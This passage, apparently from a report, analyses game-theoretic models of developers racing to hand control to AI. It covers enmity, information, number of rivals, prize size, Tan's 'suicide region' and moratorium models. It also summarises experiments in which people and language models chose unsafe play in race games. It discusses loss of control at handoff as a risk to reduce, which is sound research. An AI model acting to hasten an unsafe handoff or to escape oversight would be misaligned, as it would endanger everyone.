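| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' positions makes the race more dangerous. Teams that don't know their position plan for an average one. Once they know, those that are weak or have a rival close behind cut their safety sharply. Those safely ahead take more precautions, but not enough to offset those cuts. With five teams at an enmity of 1, though, information makes little difference, because having so many rivals has already pushed safety very low.

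Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case, and one way to lower it is to share the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the model a pledge that the winner will give away a fixed share of its profits. If the teams value the donations as highly as their own profits, a pledge of half the prize halves the effective enmity. For two teams that start at an enmity of 1 and know each other's positions, this cuts the risk from 42 to 23 percent. Enmity falls by less if the donations go to causes the teams care about less.

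Faster assurance work can also lower the risk. In the public case, the risk depends only on the ratio of µ to e, so doubling µ has the same effect as halving enmity. Armstrong and colleagues thought there was little anyone could do about µ, because the technology largely determines it. In a handoff, however, µ is the spread of head starts divided by the time full assurance takes. Tests and tools that let every team finish in six months instead of 12 would double µ. With five teams at an enmity of 1, the risk would fall from 67 to 45 percent.

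The effect of tools that speed up the work depends on which team gets them. At an enmity of 0.5, team A, which has a three-month lead, does six months of work and hands off at a risk of 50 percent. If both teams could work twice as fast, A would still take six months, but it would finish the work and face no risk. If B alone could work twice as fast, A would have to hand off after four months, at a risk of 67 percent, because B could then overtake A while taking less risk than before. Models of this kind usually leave out such differences between teams. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a later model of the race to artificial general intelligence, also gives all players the same rate of safety learning and leaves unequal investment in safety to an extension.

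### When information or extra teams make the race safer

The ranking in the table does not hold in every case. At µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams that know each other's positions face a risk of 42 percent, compared with 56 percent if each knows only its own. With private information, no team has a large enough head start to choose full safety, so every possible winner skips some safety work. With public information, a leader at least six months ahead can do all the safety work, and the chance of such a lead is one in four. The risk is zero if the teams know neither their own position nor their rival's.

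When head starts matter a great deal, a reckless winner is instead less likely under private information than under public information. Under private information, every team must be weak at once for a reckless team to win, and the probability of that falls roughly as 1/µ^n. Under public information, it is enough for the top two teams to be close, which has a probability that falls only as 1/µ.

The same reasoning explains why extra teams can occasionally help. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, with private information, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to a low of about 3 percent with three or four, then rises to 4.0 percent with five and 6.4 percent with six. Each team does less assurance work when it has more rivals, but the winner is more likely to be a strong team, and strong teams do full assurance anyway. If the teams could see each other, going from two to five would raise the risk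 from 12 to 27 percent. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that splitting teams up would be useful only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot what they knew about each other.

Another exception appears when luck affects who wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, but a developer with a three-month lead can lose it to a rival's unexpected breakthrough. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the odds of winning depend on the gap between the scores and on a number they call decisiveness. In their example, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below. At a decisiveness of 6, a team on course to hand off three months before its only rival has about an 82 percent chance of being first.

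Luck helps because it weakens the reward for cutting corners, most of all in close races, which make public information dangerous. Ignorance is at least as safe as private information at every level of luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the private case with the missile race of the 1950s. By 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. This fits the prediction that a competitor that thinks it is behind will take more risks. But the example is weak evidence for the model, because it shows how quickly the United States built missiles, not how much safety it gave up, and because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose it to illustrate the model.

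### If some assurance work costs no time

When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in a journal in 2016, they said its practical lessons would apply only if the results held in more realistic models. For a handoff, the first assumption to question is that safety always slows development. A developer can do some assurance work while it is still scaling up, and work that makes its systems more reliable may also make them more useful.

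Suppose every team reaches the minimum handoff capability with the equivalent of three months of assurance work already done. In the case with no information, this makes the handoff earlier but doesn't lower the risk, because the equilibrium fixes the total level of safety at µ/(en), however the teams reach it. With µ = 2 and e = 1, five teams still hand off at a risk of 60 percent, but after 1.8 further months of work instead of 4.8.

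The same happens to A and B when they know each other's positions and enmity is 0.5. A hands off in month 9 instead of month 12, but the risk is still 50 percent because the free work also makes B's threat to overtake more credible. At an enmity of 1, A does benefit, and its risk falls from 75 to 50 percent. B arrives in month 9 and can't hand off before then, so A keeps its three months and adds the free work to them.

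Free assurance work is still useful to a developer with a long lead, but rivals in a close race may use much of its benefit to hand off earlier. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model the tradeoff between safety and speed differently. Their firms divide scarce resources between the two, so safety work slows a firm down even if it can do both at once. Splitting the same total resources among more firms moves a larger share to speed and raises the risk of doom once someone succeeds.

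### If a rushed handoff might succeed

The model also has risk falling in a straight line, from certain disaster with no assurance work to perfect safety after 12 months. Few people would describe a handoff that way. A developer may think its systems are quite likely to be aligned already, and that testing will find more problems in the first months than in the last.

This example replaces the straight line with the curve from the earlier worked example, 0.5e^(−0.1t), which starts at 50 percent. It has two teams, µ = 2 and an enmity of 1. If nobody knows who is ahead, each team does about one month of assurance work, compared with 12 months under the straight line, and hands off at a risk of 45 percent instead of zero. At an enmity of 0.5, each team does about five months, and the risk is 29 percent.

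The change has two causes. Skipping a month of work by hurrying now adds at most five points of risk, down from more than eight. Hurrying also has a greater benefit, because a team that wins the race with little preparation now has a fair chance of success.

With public information, the new curve removes most of the benefit of lower enmity. Under the straight line, A's three-month lead gave it six months of work at an enmity of 0.5, because B could overtake A only with a handoff that was likely to fail. If B has a 50 percent chance of success on the day it arrives, it would rather take that chance than let A win, so A must hand off before B arrives, after three months of work, at a risk of 37 percent. A gets more time than its lead only if enmity is below about 0.2, and even at 0.1 it gets only eight months.

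A developer should be careful with the rule that a lead of Δ gives Δ/e of assurance. The rule depends on rivals believing that a hasty handoff would be a disaster. A rival that is more optimistic about its own systems will hand off as soon as it can, and the leader then has only its actual lead to work with.

### If the losers can also cause a disaster

In the original model, only the winner's safety matters. That is reasonable if the first successful handoff gives the winner enough power to prevent later disasters. But the losing developers have also been running powerful systems throughout the race, and they may later make handoffs of their own. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their own model, noting that a state that has lost might still try to develop superintelligence, which would change both the risk and everyone's choices.

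Emery-Xu and colleagues let the winner supply a share γ of overall safety and the loser supply the rest. For two teams with no information, and with luck left out, the equilibrium becomes:

s = µ(γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e))/(2e)

At µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero when overall safety depends only on the winner. It is 25 percent if the loser supplies a quarter of overall safety and 50 percent if it supplies half. When the loser contributes, part of each team's safety work protects a future in which its rival has won. A team with an enmity of 1 puts no value on that future, so it does less safety work. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams still choose full safety because each cares enough about the other's success.

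With private or public information, the loser is usually the less capable team and has usually done less assurance work, so counting its safety also raises the risk even if nobody changes their plans. The figures in the risk table leave this danger out, so a developer that expects its rivals' systems to remain dangerous after its own handoff should not rely on them.

### If rivals can watch and react

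The assumption that every team chooses once and never reconsiders is the one that fits a handoff least well. A developer doing assurance work can learn in month 4 that a rival has stopped or started testing, and change its own date. Armstrong and colleagues justify their equilibrium partly by imagining that teams keep reducing their safety little by little as they see the others do so. But teams that can react to each other in this way may also be willing to wait when they see others waiting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can change speed at any time, the threat of a race later can be enough to keep them from racing now.

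Restraint also depends on how many dates the rivals can choose from. In the racing-to-the-precipice model, a team can always undercut its rival by a few days, so restraint breaks down easily. Roussel and colleagues allow only two choices, to race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe or to pause and make development safe. When luck plays a small part and two equally capable states care only about winning, their formulas give two stable outcomes, both pausing or both racing, if C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. On the enmity scale, this range runs from roughly 0.39 down to 0.10. A regulator might similarly make waiting more stable by allowing handoffs only at a few fixed checkpoints, since nobody could then gain by going slightly earlier.

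*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people react in a race. More than 300 participants, in pairs, chose between safe and unsafe development in each of at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately. It also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

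Players were about as reckless when that maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60, although the researchers had expected its size to matter. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind took more risks and those who were ahead took fewer, though the statistical support for this was weaker. Players who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more of them later.

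The effect of being ahead or behind agrees with the model, in which weak teams and threatened leaders do the least assurance work. The other findings do not fit it well. A team in the model responds to the exact level of risk and never sees its rival move, while the participants seemed to pay more attention to each other than to the risk. These results come from an exploratory analysis done after the main predictions failed. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment shows little about how people behave when a rival's mistake could ruin them too.

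In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five players. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, and rewording the game could change their choices. A developer that asks its AI systems to simulate rivals and suggest a handoff date should check for such errors first.

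## Putting in the number of rivals and the size of the prize

In the racing-to-the-precipice model, the team with the highest score always wins, and enmity alone determines how much it matters who wins. Gan's multi-lab model adds a prize of adjustable size, which a late lab can still win. A user can therefore see separately how the number of rivals, the value of the prize and the advantage of a head start change a developer's timing.

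### A contest with a shared danger

Each of N labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps that share constant. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest. The capability share determines T, the month in which the lab reaches top-expert-dominating AI. Gan's single-lab model ends at the same milestone.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is none, every lab is worth B, and one lab also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. The chance that lab n wins is

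p = e^(−κTₙ) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all labs)

The contest sensitivity, κ, sets how much an early arrival helps. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. At κ = 0 the prize is a lottery and arrival dates don't matter, while a very large κ makes the race winner-take-all. Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies the odds by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals then has a 55 percent chance of winning, up from 33 percent if all three were level.

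The prize's share of the industry's total value is π = Π/(Π + NB), where Π is the prize, N is the number of labs, and B is what a lab keeps if it loses a race that ends safely. The main calculation has three labs and sets Π to three times B, so π is one half and a lab that loses safely keeps a quarter of what the winner has.

### When a lab accepts another month of delay

Let V, the value of a month, be the amount by which the industry's total hazard falls if every lab arrives a month later. As in the single-lab model, V is positive only because labs learn about safety while they wait.

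Now suppose one lab considers a month's delay on its own, while the others keep to their dates. If all N labs are alike, each accounts for 1/N of the hazard, so the industry's hazard falls by only V/N. The lab pays for this in two ways. It receives its profits a month later, which costs it the discount rate, r. Its chance of winning also falls by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Multiplying that by the prize and dividing by what the lab expects to be worth, Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab accepts the delay if

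V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the labs delay together. The hazard falls by the full V and no lab's odds of winning change, so the labs as a group accept the month's delay if V ≥ r.

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. With three labs and a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, the racing hurdle is about 8.3 percent, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of it. Another 0.5 points, (N − 1)r, arise because each lab ignores the two thirds of the hazard reduction that it would get if the others waited too. The remaining 7.5 points arise because a lab that waits loses some of its chance of winning to its rivals.

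### What the calibrated model gives

The table shows Gan's main results. Research cannot exceed 95 percent of computing power because safety always gets 5 percent.

| Case | Research share | Months to arrival | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, κ halved | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
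| Three labs, κ doubled | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, κ = 0 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Removing one of the three labs delays arrival by almost ten months, and halving the advantage of a head start delays it by a little more than eleven. Changes in the other direction can bring arrival forward only a little. With four labs, the hurdle is 10.6 percent, which is more than V reaches at any research share. Every lab therefore does as much research as it can, and adding a fifth lab has no further effect.

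The 69-month schedule assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, which a user may not want to accept. By the end, the labs have about 2,900 times as much computing power as at the start, so they can reach the finish with 0.06 percent of it. The version limited to 12 months of delay is closer to a choice that real developers might face, since somebody not bound by the rule would eventually catch up. Its risk of 47 percent is not much lower than the risk when two labs race each other.

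Racing adds 69 percentage points of risk compared with the common rule, but the share of that gap due to the contest depends on what else has changed. If the contest disappears and nothing else changes, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab first starts to count all the harm its own research could do, perhaps because of strict liability, the hurdle drops to 2.75 percent and the risk to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

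The order in which the two causes are added matters because their effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates responds three times as strongly to every reason to go faster, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent.

Labs offset part of the benefit of better safety research by moving faster. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their original speed. Instead, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk ends up at 66 percent. Free assurance work had a similar effect in the precipice model.

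### How far to trust the calibration

The 18 months and 75 percent for three racing labs are again the AI Futures Project's judgments, not results. Gan assumes that labs moving at that speed spend half their computing power on research, then chooses κ so that three labs would want to race that fast. At that speed, V is 8.3 percent a month. Discounting and the uncounted hazard account for 0.75 percentage points of this, and Gan's method attributes the rest to the contest. If real labs hurry for another reason, such as a belief that the danger is much smaller than it is in the model, the method counts that as eagerness for the prize.

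The results also change if the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75. The racing hurdle that fits is then only 1.7 percent a month, and the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second. Below a full-speed risk of about 12 percent, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the uncounted hazard alone make labs race faster than the assumed speed.

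The fit fails for short races too. If full-speed development takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50 percent research an equilibrium, because the danger per month is so high that finishing sooner avoids a lot of it. Keeping κ at 0.075 still gives an answer, but an extreme one. In a race that would take nine months at the assumed speed, the labs go as fast as they can and finish in seven.

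The most important assumption about the number of rivals is how an additional lab changes the danger. In the main version, each of the N labs carries 1/N of a fixed total hazard, so a fourth lab makes the other three less dangerous. Gan also tries a version where every lab brings its own fixed hazard. The hurdle then peaks at three labs and falls slightly after that, so more labs need not race harder. Total risk still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

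### Using the hurdle for a handoff

Gan's dates mark the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI, not a handoff. A developer might hand off well before then, once its systems reach the minimum handoff capability. In both of Gan's models the danger is over once top-expert-dominating AI arrives, but much of the danger in a handoff begins when the developer gives up control.

The hurdle is easier to carry over because it only compares the safety gained in a month with what is lost by waiting. The following illustration is not one of Gan's results. It uses Gan's values for κ, r and the prize with the earlier handoff curve, R = 0.5e^(−0.1t), and assumes that the handoff date decides the contest. The hazard of a handoff at risk R is −ln(1 − R), and a month of assurance work lowers it by 0.1R/(1 − R).

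If one handoff settles everything and each of the N developers is equally likely to make it, each carries 1/N of the hazard and stops when 0.1R/(1 − R) = Nr + κ(N − 1)π. If instead every developer eventually hands off and any of these handoffs can ruin everyone, each carries its whole hazard and stops when 0.1R/(1 − R) = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

| Developers | Month and risk if one handoff settles everything | Month and total risk if every handoff is dangerous |
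|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.1 months, 33% | 9.2 months, 36% |
| Three | 1.0 month, 45% | 8.4 months, 52% |
| Four | At once, 50% | 8.7 months, 61% |
| Five | At once, 50% | 9.2 months, 67% |

In the middle column, more rivals mean a much earlier handoff. A developer with four equal rivals expects its own preparation to matter only one time in five, so it hardly prepares. In the right-hand column, the handoff date barely changes. Another rival makes the developer more likely to lose the lead if it delays by a month, but it also makes the prize a smaller part of what the developer can expect, and the two effects nearly cancel. The world is still worse off with more developers, because it has to survive more handoffs.

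A user should therefore decide whether the losers' systems stay dangerous before settling the exact number of rivals. Under a common rule, that choice affects the outcome much less. Three developers would wait 41 months if the losers' systems stay dangerous and 30 months if they don't, and the total risk would be about 2.5 percent either way.

### When more rivals share the same resources

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described earlier, firms divide a fixed pool and move a larger share of it to speed when there are more of them. Gan's model suits questions about a separately funded entrant, and the fixed-pool model those about a merger or about researchers who leave a company and take some of its staff and investors with them.

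Their model also has a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm's expected benefit from achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work) outweighs the expected danger. Firms keep racing above that number, even though success then has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so while others are racing it may as well join and hope to win.

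If a developer would rather nobody handed off to AI than do so itself at the planned risk, then only its rivals are keeping it in the race. It has a strong interest in an agreement, and it is using the stopping rule to choose among outcomes it would rather avoid. UChicago Harris reports Bueno de Mesquita's view that this can explain why company leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on development, since rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to cut safety.

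More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives reverses at the same critical number of firms. With fewer firms, extra resources lower that risk because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, but with more firms they raise it. A cap on computing power could therefore make handoffs more dangerous if only two or three developers are in the race. A regulator would need to know the critical number in practice, and the model does not provide it.

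### How people play race games

These models assume that developers calculate which choice serves them best. Experiments with race games offer some evidence on whether people behave this way, though the conditions in all of them are very different from those at an AI company.

The games come from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Simulated players race for a large prize and tend to copy those who do well. An unsafe player moves s times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability p. When the prize is much larger than anything earned along the way, everyone is better off if all play safe, provided p is above 1 − 1/s. But in a two-player race, unsafe play spreads unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5 these limits are 33 and 78 percent, and between them the players end up playing unsafe even though all of them would be better off playing safe.

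Han and colleagues find that this range grows with the number of teams, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one reckless team, and that team wins. For N teams, their method gives an upper limit of 1 − 1/(cs), with c = N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). The limit rises to 88 percent with three teams and 94 percent with five, so even a very high chance of ruin would not keep a five-team race safe. The lower limit stays at 33 percent.

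The two-player experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, described earlier, turned this into a game played for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each round paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units, and the player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. If a setback occurred, the winner lost all their earnings.

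On average, people chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk of a setback was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Pham and colleagues calculated a theoretical benchmark for the same game of 99, 98 and 2 percent, respectively. People therefore chose the unsafe option less often than the theory predicts when the maximum risk was 10 or 60 percent, and much more often when it was 90 percent. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, so its difference from the other two is a little less certain.

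An opponent's unsafe move multiplied the odds that a player would choose unsafe next by about 2.3. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, did not predict how they played. The statistical model left most of the variation between choices unexplained.

The experiment can't be used to estimate N or κ, because every game had two players and the same prize. It does suggest that a developer should not expect rivals to slow down just because the danger has increased, particularly if those rivals have recently seen someone else cut corners.

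### Language models in larger races

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game, and compared 60 plays by each model with the 340 human plays. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Each model kept to a fairly narrow style of play, while the people as a group used all eleven common patterns the researchers identified. A simulation that uses the same model for every player will probably make rivals look more alike than they are.

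Two small OpenAI models played 180 races with three, four or five players, making 6,120 decisions in total. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option in 16 percent of its decisions with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so in 84, 87 and 84 percent of its decisions, respectively.

The lack of a steady increase is poor evidence against the theory, because adding players changes the game in other ways. When everyone plays safe, each player earns 4/N − 1 units a round. That is 1 unit with two players and 0.33 with three, but a loss of 0.2 with five. A larger group therefore makes safety less attractive even apart from the race for the prize. The prompts also get longer, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and level of risk.

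The wording of the prompt affected the rate of unsafe play far more than the number of players did. Telling a model to act as a very cautious or very bold executive changed that rate by 50 to 98 percentage points. A developer that uses such simulations to predict its rivals will get results that largely reflect how it described their character in the prompt.

### What to enter for the number of rivals

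Counting every company with advanced AI usually overstates the number of rivals, because some are too far behind to matter much. In Gan's formula, a rival that will arrive d months after the others has e^(−κd) times the weight of a rival level with them. With κ = 0.075, a rival one year behind counts as about 0.4 of a rival, and a rival two years behind counts as about 0.17. If κ is higher, distant rivals count for less.

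Rivals that use the same methods are not independent either. Suppose a developer has one rival at its own level, and each has a 50% chance of winning. A third company then obtains the rival's methods through a leak and keeps pace with it exactly. The formula lowers the developer's chance to a third, as though the third company had brought a new approach. It would be more accurate to count the rival and the third company as one contender, at least until their work diverges.

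The same correction applies to the overtaking rate, h. In the earlier worked example, three independent rivals with a rate of 3 percent a month each gave a total of 9 percent and a handoff after 5.6 months. If 2 of each rival's 3 percentage points came from a single shared breakthrough that would carry all three past the developer together, the total would be 2 + 3 × 1, or 5 percent, and the best time for the handoff would be after 9.2 months. If the whole rate were shared, the three would be equivalent to one rival, and the best time would be after 12.8 months.

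Shared methods are not good news overall, though. A leak from the developer can bring every rival closer at once, so a user who lowers the number of independent rivals should also shorten the developer's lead. Companies that copy each other still make separate handoffs. If the losers' systems remain dangerous, each copying company adds to the total risk even when it adds nothing to the competition, so the user needs a larger count of companies for estimating risk than for modeling the competition.

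The distribution of influence among rivals can matter as well as their number. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the race game of Han and colleagues on networks of 100 to about 1,000 players. When every player had the same number of neighbours, the results hardly differed from those of a race in which all players competed with each other. When a few players had far more connections than the rest, unsafe play fell in almost all settings. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so the size of the effect means little here, but the result is a reason to look closely at the developer whose practices the others tend to follow.

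### What to enter for the prize

The prize is the difference between winning and coming second safely. A company's total revenue, or the value of advanced AI to the world, overstates the prize if the runner-up would get much of it too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm's profit rises steadily with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so there is no single prize, and a firm that is slightly behind earns only slightly less.

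To use Gan's formula, a developer can estimate what it would keep if it came second in a race that ended safely, as a fraction of what the winner would have. Gan's figures imply a quarter. If the fraction is a half, perhaps because customers want two suppliers, then Π equals B, and with three labs π falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The racing labs in Gan then spend 8 percent of their computing power on research instead of 50 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. In the example where every handoff is dangerous, the handoff moves from 8.4 to 13.4 months and the total risk falls from 52 to 34 percent.

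Halving κ has the same effect as halving π, because the hurdle depends only on their product. A careful estimate of the prize is therefore no use with a careless guess at κ, which measures how much a head start helps. A user can choose κ by estimating how likely a developer would be to beat a single rival if it handed off a year earlier. Gan's value corresponds to a 71 percent chance, and κ = 0.245 corresponds to 95 percent. At that higher value, three developers competing for the original prize would hand off after less than a month of assurance work, at a total risk of 84 percent.

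A handoff could justify a higher κ than the commercial contest Gan had in mind. If AI systems improve themselves quickly once they take over the research, the advantage of starting early keeps growing, whereas a company that releases a product first may lose its customers to a better product the next year. The choice of κ is therefore a judgment about how fast AI will progress after the handoff, and someone who expects slower progress can reasonably use Gan's value or a lower one.

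Each developer's handoff date depends on what it believes about the prize, even if that belief is wrong. A user who thinks second place would be comfortable should still enter a large prize for a rival that expects the winner to take everything, because that rival will hurry anyway.

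## Judging whether rivals will wait

A failed handoff could ruin every developer, including those that had waited. If this shared danger makes rivals hold back, a developer has more time for its own assurance work. In several race models, a worse catastrophe makes all the players more patient, but in one it doesn't change when they act.

### A danger that cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan models two players that can each deploy AGI at any moment. To apply this to a handoff, a user has to treat deployment as the handoff and assume that the first one settles the race. Tan calls the player that deploys the leader and the other the follower. With R as the risk that the deployment ends in catastrophe, their payoffs are:

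leader: (1 − S)(1 − R)Π − RD − I

follower: S(1 − R)Π − RD

Here Π is the value of a successful deployment, S is the follower's share of it, D is the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe, and I is what the leader must spend to deploy. Tan expects S to be close to zero.

The expected cost of catastrophe, RD, is in both payoffs because the follower suffers just as much as the leader. It therefore drops out when a player compares the two. Leading is better than following whenever the prize is above

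I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − R))

Suppose I is 1, R is 50 percent and the follower gets nothing. Each player then wants to deploy once the prize exceeds 2, whether D is 10 or 100. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if the prize exceeds 12 when D is 10, or 102 when D is 100. If the follower's losses are counted too, the prize must exceed 22 or 202. At a prize of 5 and a D of 10, the leader expects to lose 3.5 and the follower 5, so each would rather lead than follow, though both would be better off if neither deployed.

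Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It gets wider as D rises, because D does not affect the decision to deploy. For the same reason, Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, even if it convinced everyone that D is larger than they had thought.

In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, but the result comes from comparing payoffs at a single moment, and Tan leaves the best date to future research. Using the formula to choose a date gives an extreme answer. If deploying costs 1 percent of the prize, a player wants to deploy first as soon as its chance of success reaches 1 percent. A developer about to hand off has already spent most of the money, so it would deploy even sooner.

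### The saviour premium

So far both players have had the same risk. If a developer believes that its own deployment would be safer than its rival's, the advantage of leading grows by

D × (rival's risk − own risk)

Tan calls this the saviour premium. In the example, suppose the developer puts its own risk at 50 percent and its rival's at 55 percent. With D at 10, the premium is 0.5, and the developer needs a prize of 1 instead of 2 to deploy. With D at 100, the premium is 5, and the developer would deploy even if success were worth nothing to it.

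A developer that is very worried about catastrophe may therefore hurry more than one that is not. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who have each justified moving fast partly by a belief that others would be less safe. They cannot all be right that the others are less safe. If two equally careful developers each believe this about the other, both move sooner with no gain in safety.

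The premium multiplies a large loss, D, by the difference between two risks that nobody can measure well. When D is 100, an error of five percentage points is enough to change the decision. A developer should at least estimate its rival's risk by the same method as its own, and ask someone outside the company to do the same. The developer's belief about its rival also affects Q, the loss if overtaken, in the stopping rule, where it moved the handoff date by about a year.

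### Does waiting change anything?

Tan compares only two situations, leading and following. In a third, nobody deploys and each player gets zero, which is better than losing 3.5 or 5. Tan leaves it out because the race is already under way and the rival will deploy anyway. In Tan's account, a nuclear standoff differs because a side that does not strike first can expect to survive. The threshold for striking then rises with D, and with the same numbers it would be 12 or 102.

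Most real cases probably lie between these two. Suppose that if the developer waits, its rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody does. This extends Tan's example, using invented values of q. The developer then wants to deploy if the prize exceeds 2 + (1 − q)D.

| Chance that the rival deploys if the developer waits | Prize needed if D = 10 | Prize needed if D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
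| 90% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 |
| 0% | 12 | 102 |

The size of the catastrophe matters in every row except the top one. When D is 100, even a one-in-ten chance that waiting prevents the deployment makes a large difference.

Tan's result also depends on the rival deploying at the same level of safety. If the rival is certain to deploy but the developer's restraint gives it time to lower its risk from 50 to 40 percent, the developer wants to go first only when the prize reaches 4 or 22.

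In the racing-to-the-precipice model, the catastrophe falls on everyone too, but the size of the loss, D, usually matters because a team that is behind can overtake only by cutting its own safety. The exception is when teams are exactly level and know it. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so with no lead it does no assurance work at any level of enmity. With a three-month lead, a prize of 5 and a D of 10, enmity is one third and the leader has time for nine months of assurance work. If D is 100, enmity is about 0.05 and the leader can do the full 12 months. Tan's result therefore suits a level race better than one with a clear leader. Tan similarly expects a leader to put safety first for as long as it can verify that its rival is far from deploying.

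### When a worse catastrophe encourages restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline speed or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI. Both receive a payoff, but that country's is larger. If the first-mover advantage is larger than the perceived downside of accelerating, the countries tend to accelerate. If the downside is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

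The second case resembles the earlier two-developer example in which B's success was worth 0.8 to A. Each side would wait if it expected the other to wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, like the 0.8 case. States would race because they think superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and because they care about survival. But the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, since it could lead to great-power war or loss of control over the AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

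Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, when each side can still decide whether to take part. The distinction is fair, but a handoff may be closer to the case Abraham and colleagues describe than to Tan's, because developers can be racing to build stronger systems and still not have decided when to stop checking those systems' work.

In the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, whether two equal states wait depends on C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning. Both race if C is below about 1.6, and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, either outcome is stable.

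Now suppose one state is ahead and would have a 90 percent chance of winning if both made the same choice. The formulas then give these results:

- If C is below about 1, both states race.
- If C is between about 1 and 3.7, the state that is ahead pauses and the other races.
- If C is above about 3.7, both pause, and no other outcome is stable.

In the middle range, pausing lowers the leading state's chance of winning from 90 to 67 percent. It also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 5 percent, because only a win by the other state still carries any risk. The leader pauses even without an agreement and without expecting its rival to do the same. A developer with a clear lead can therefore have a selfish reason to take its time, but the developer behind it may not have one.

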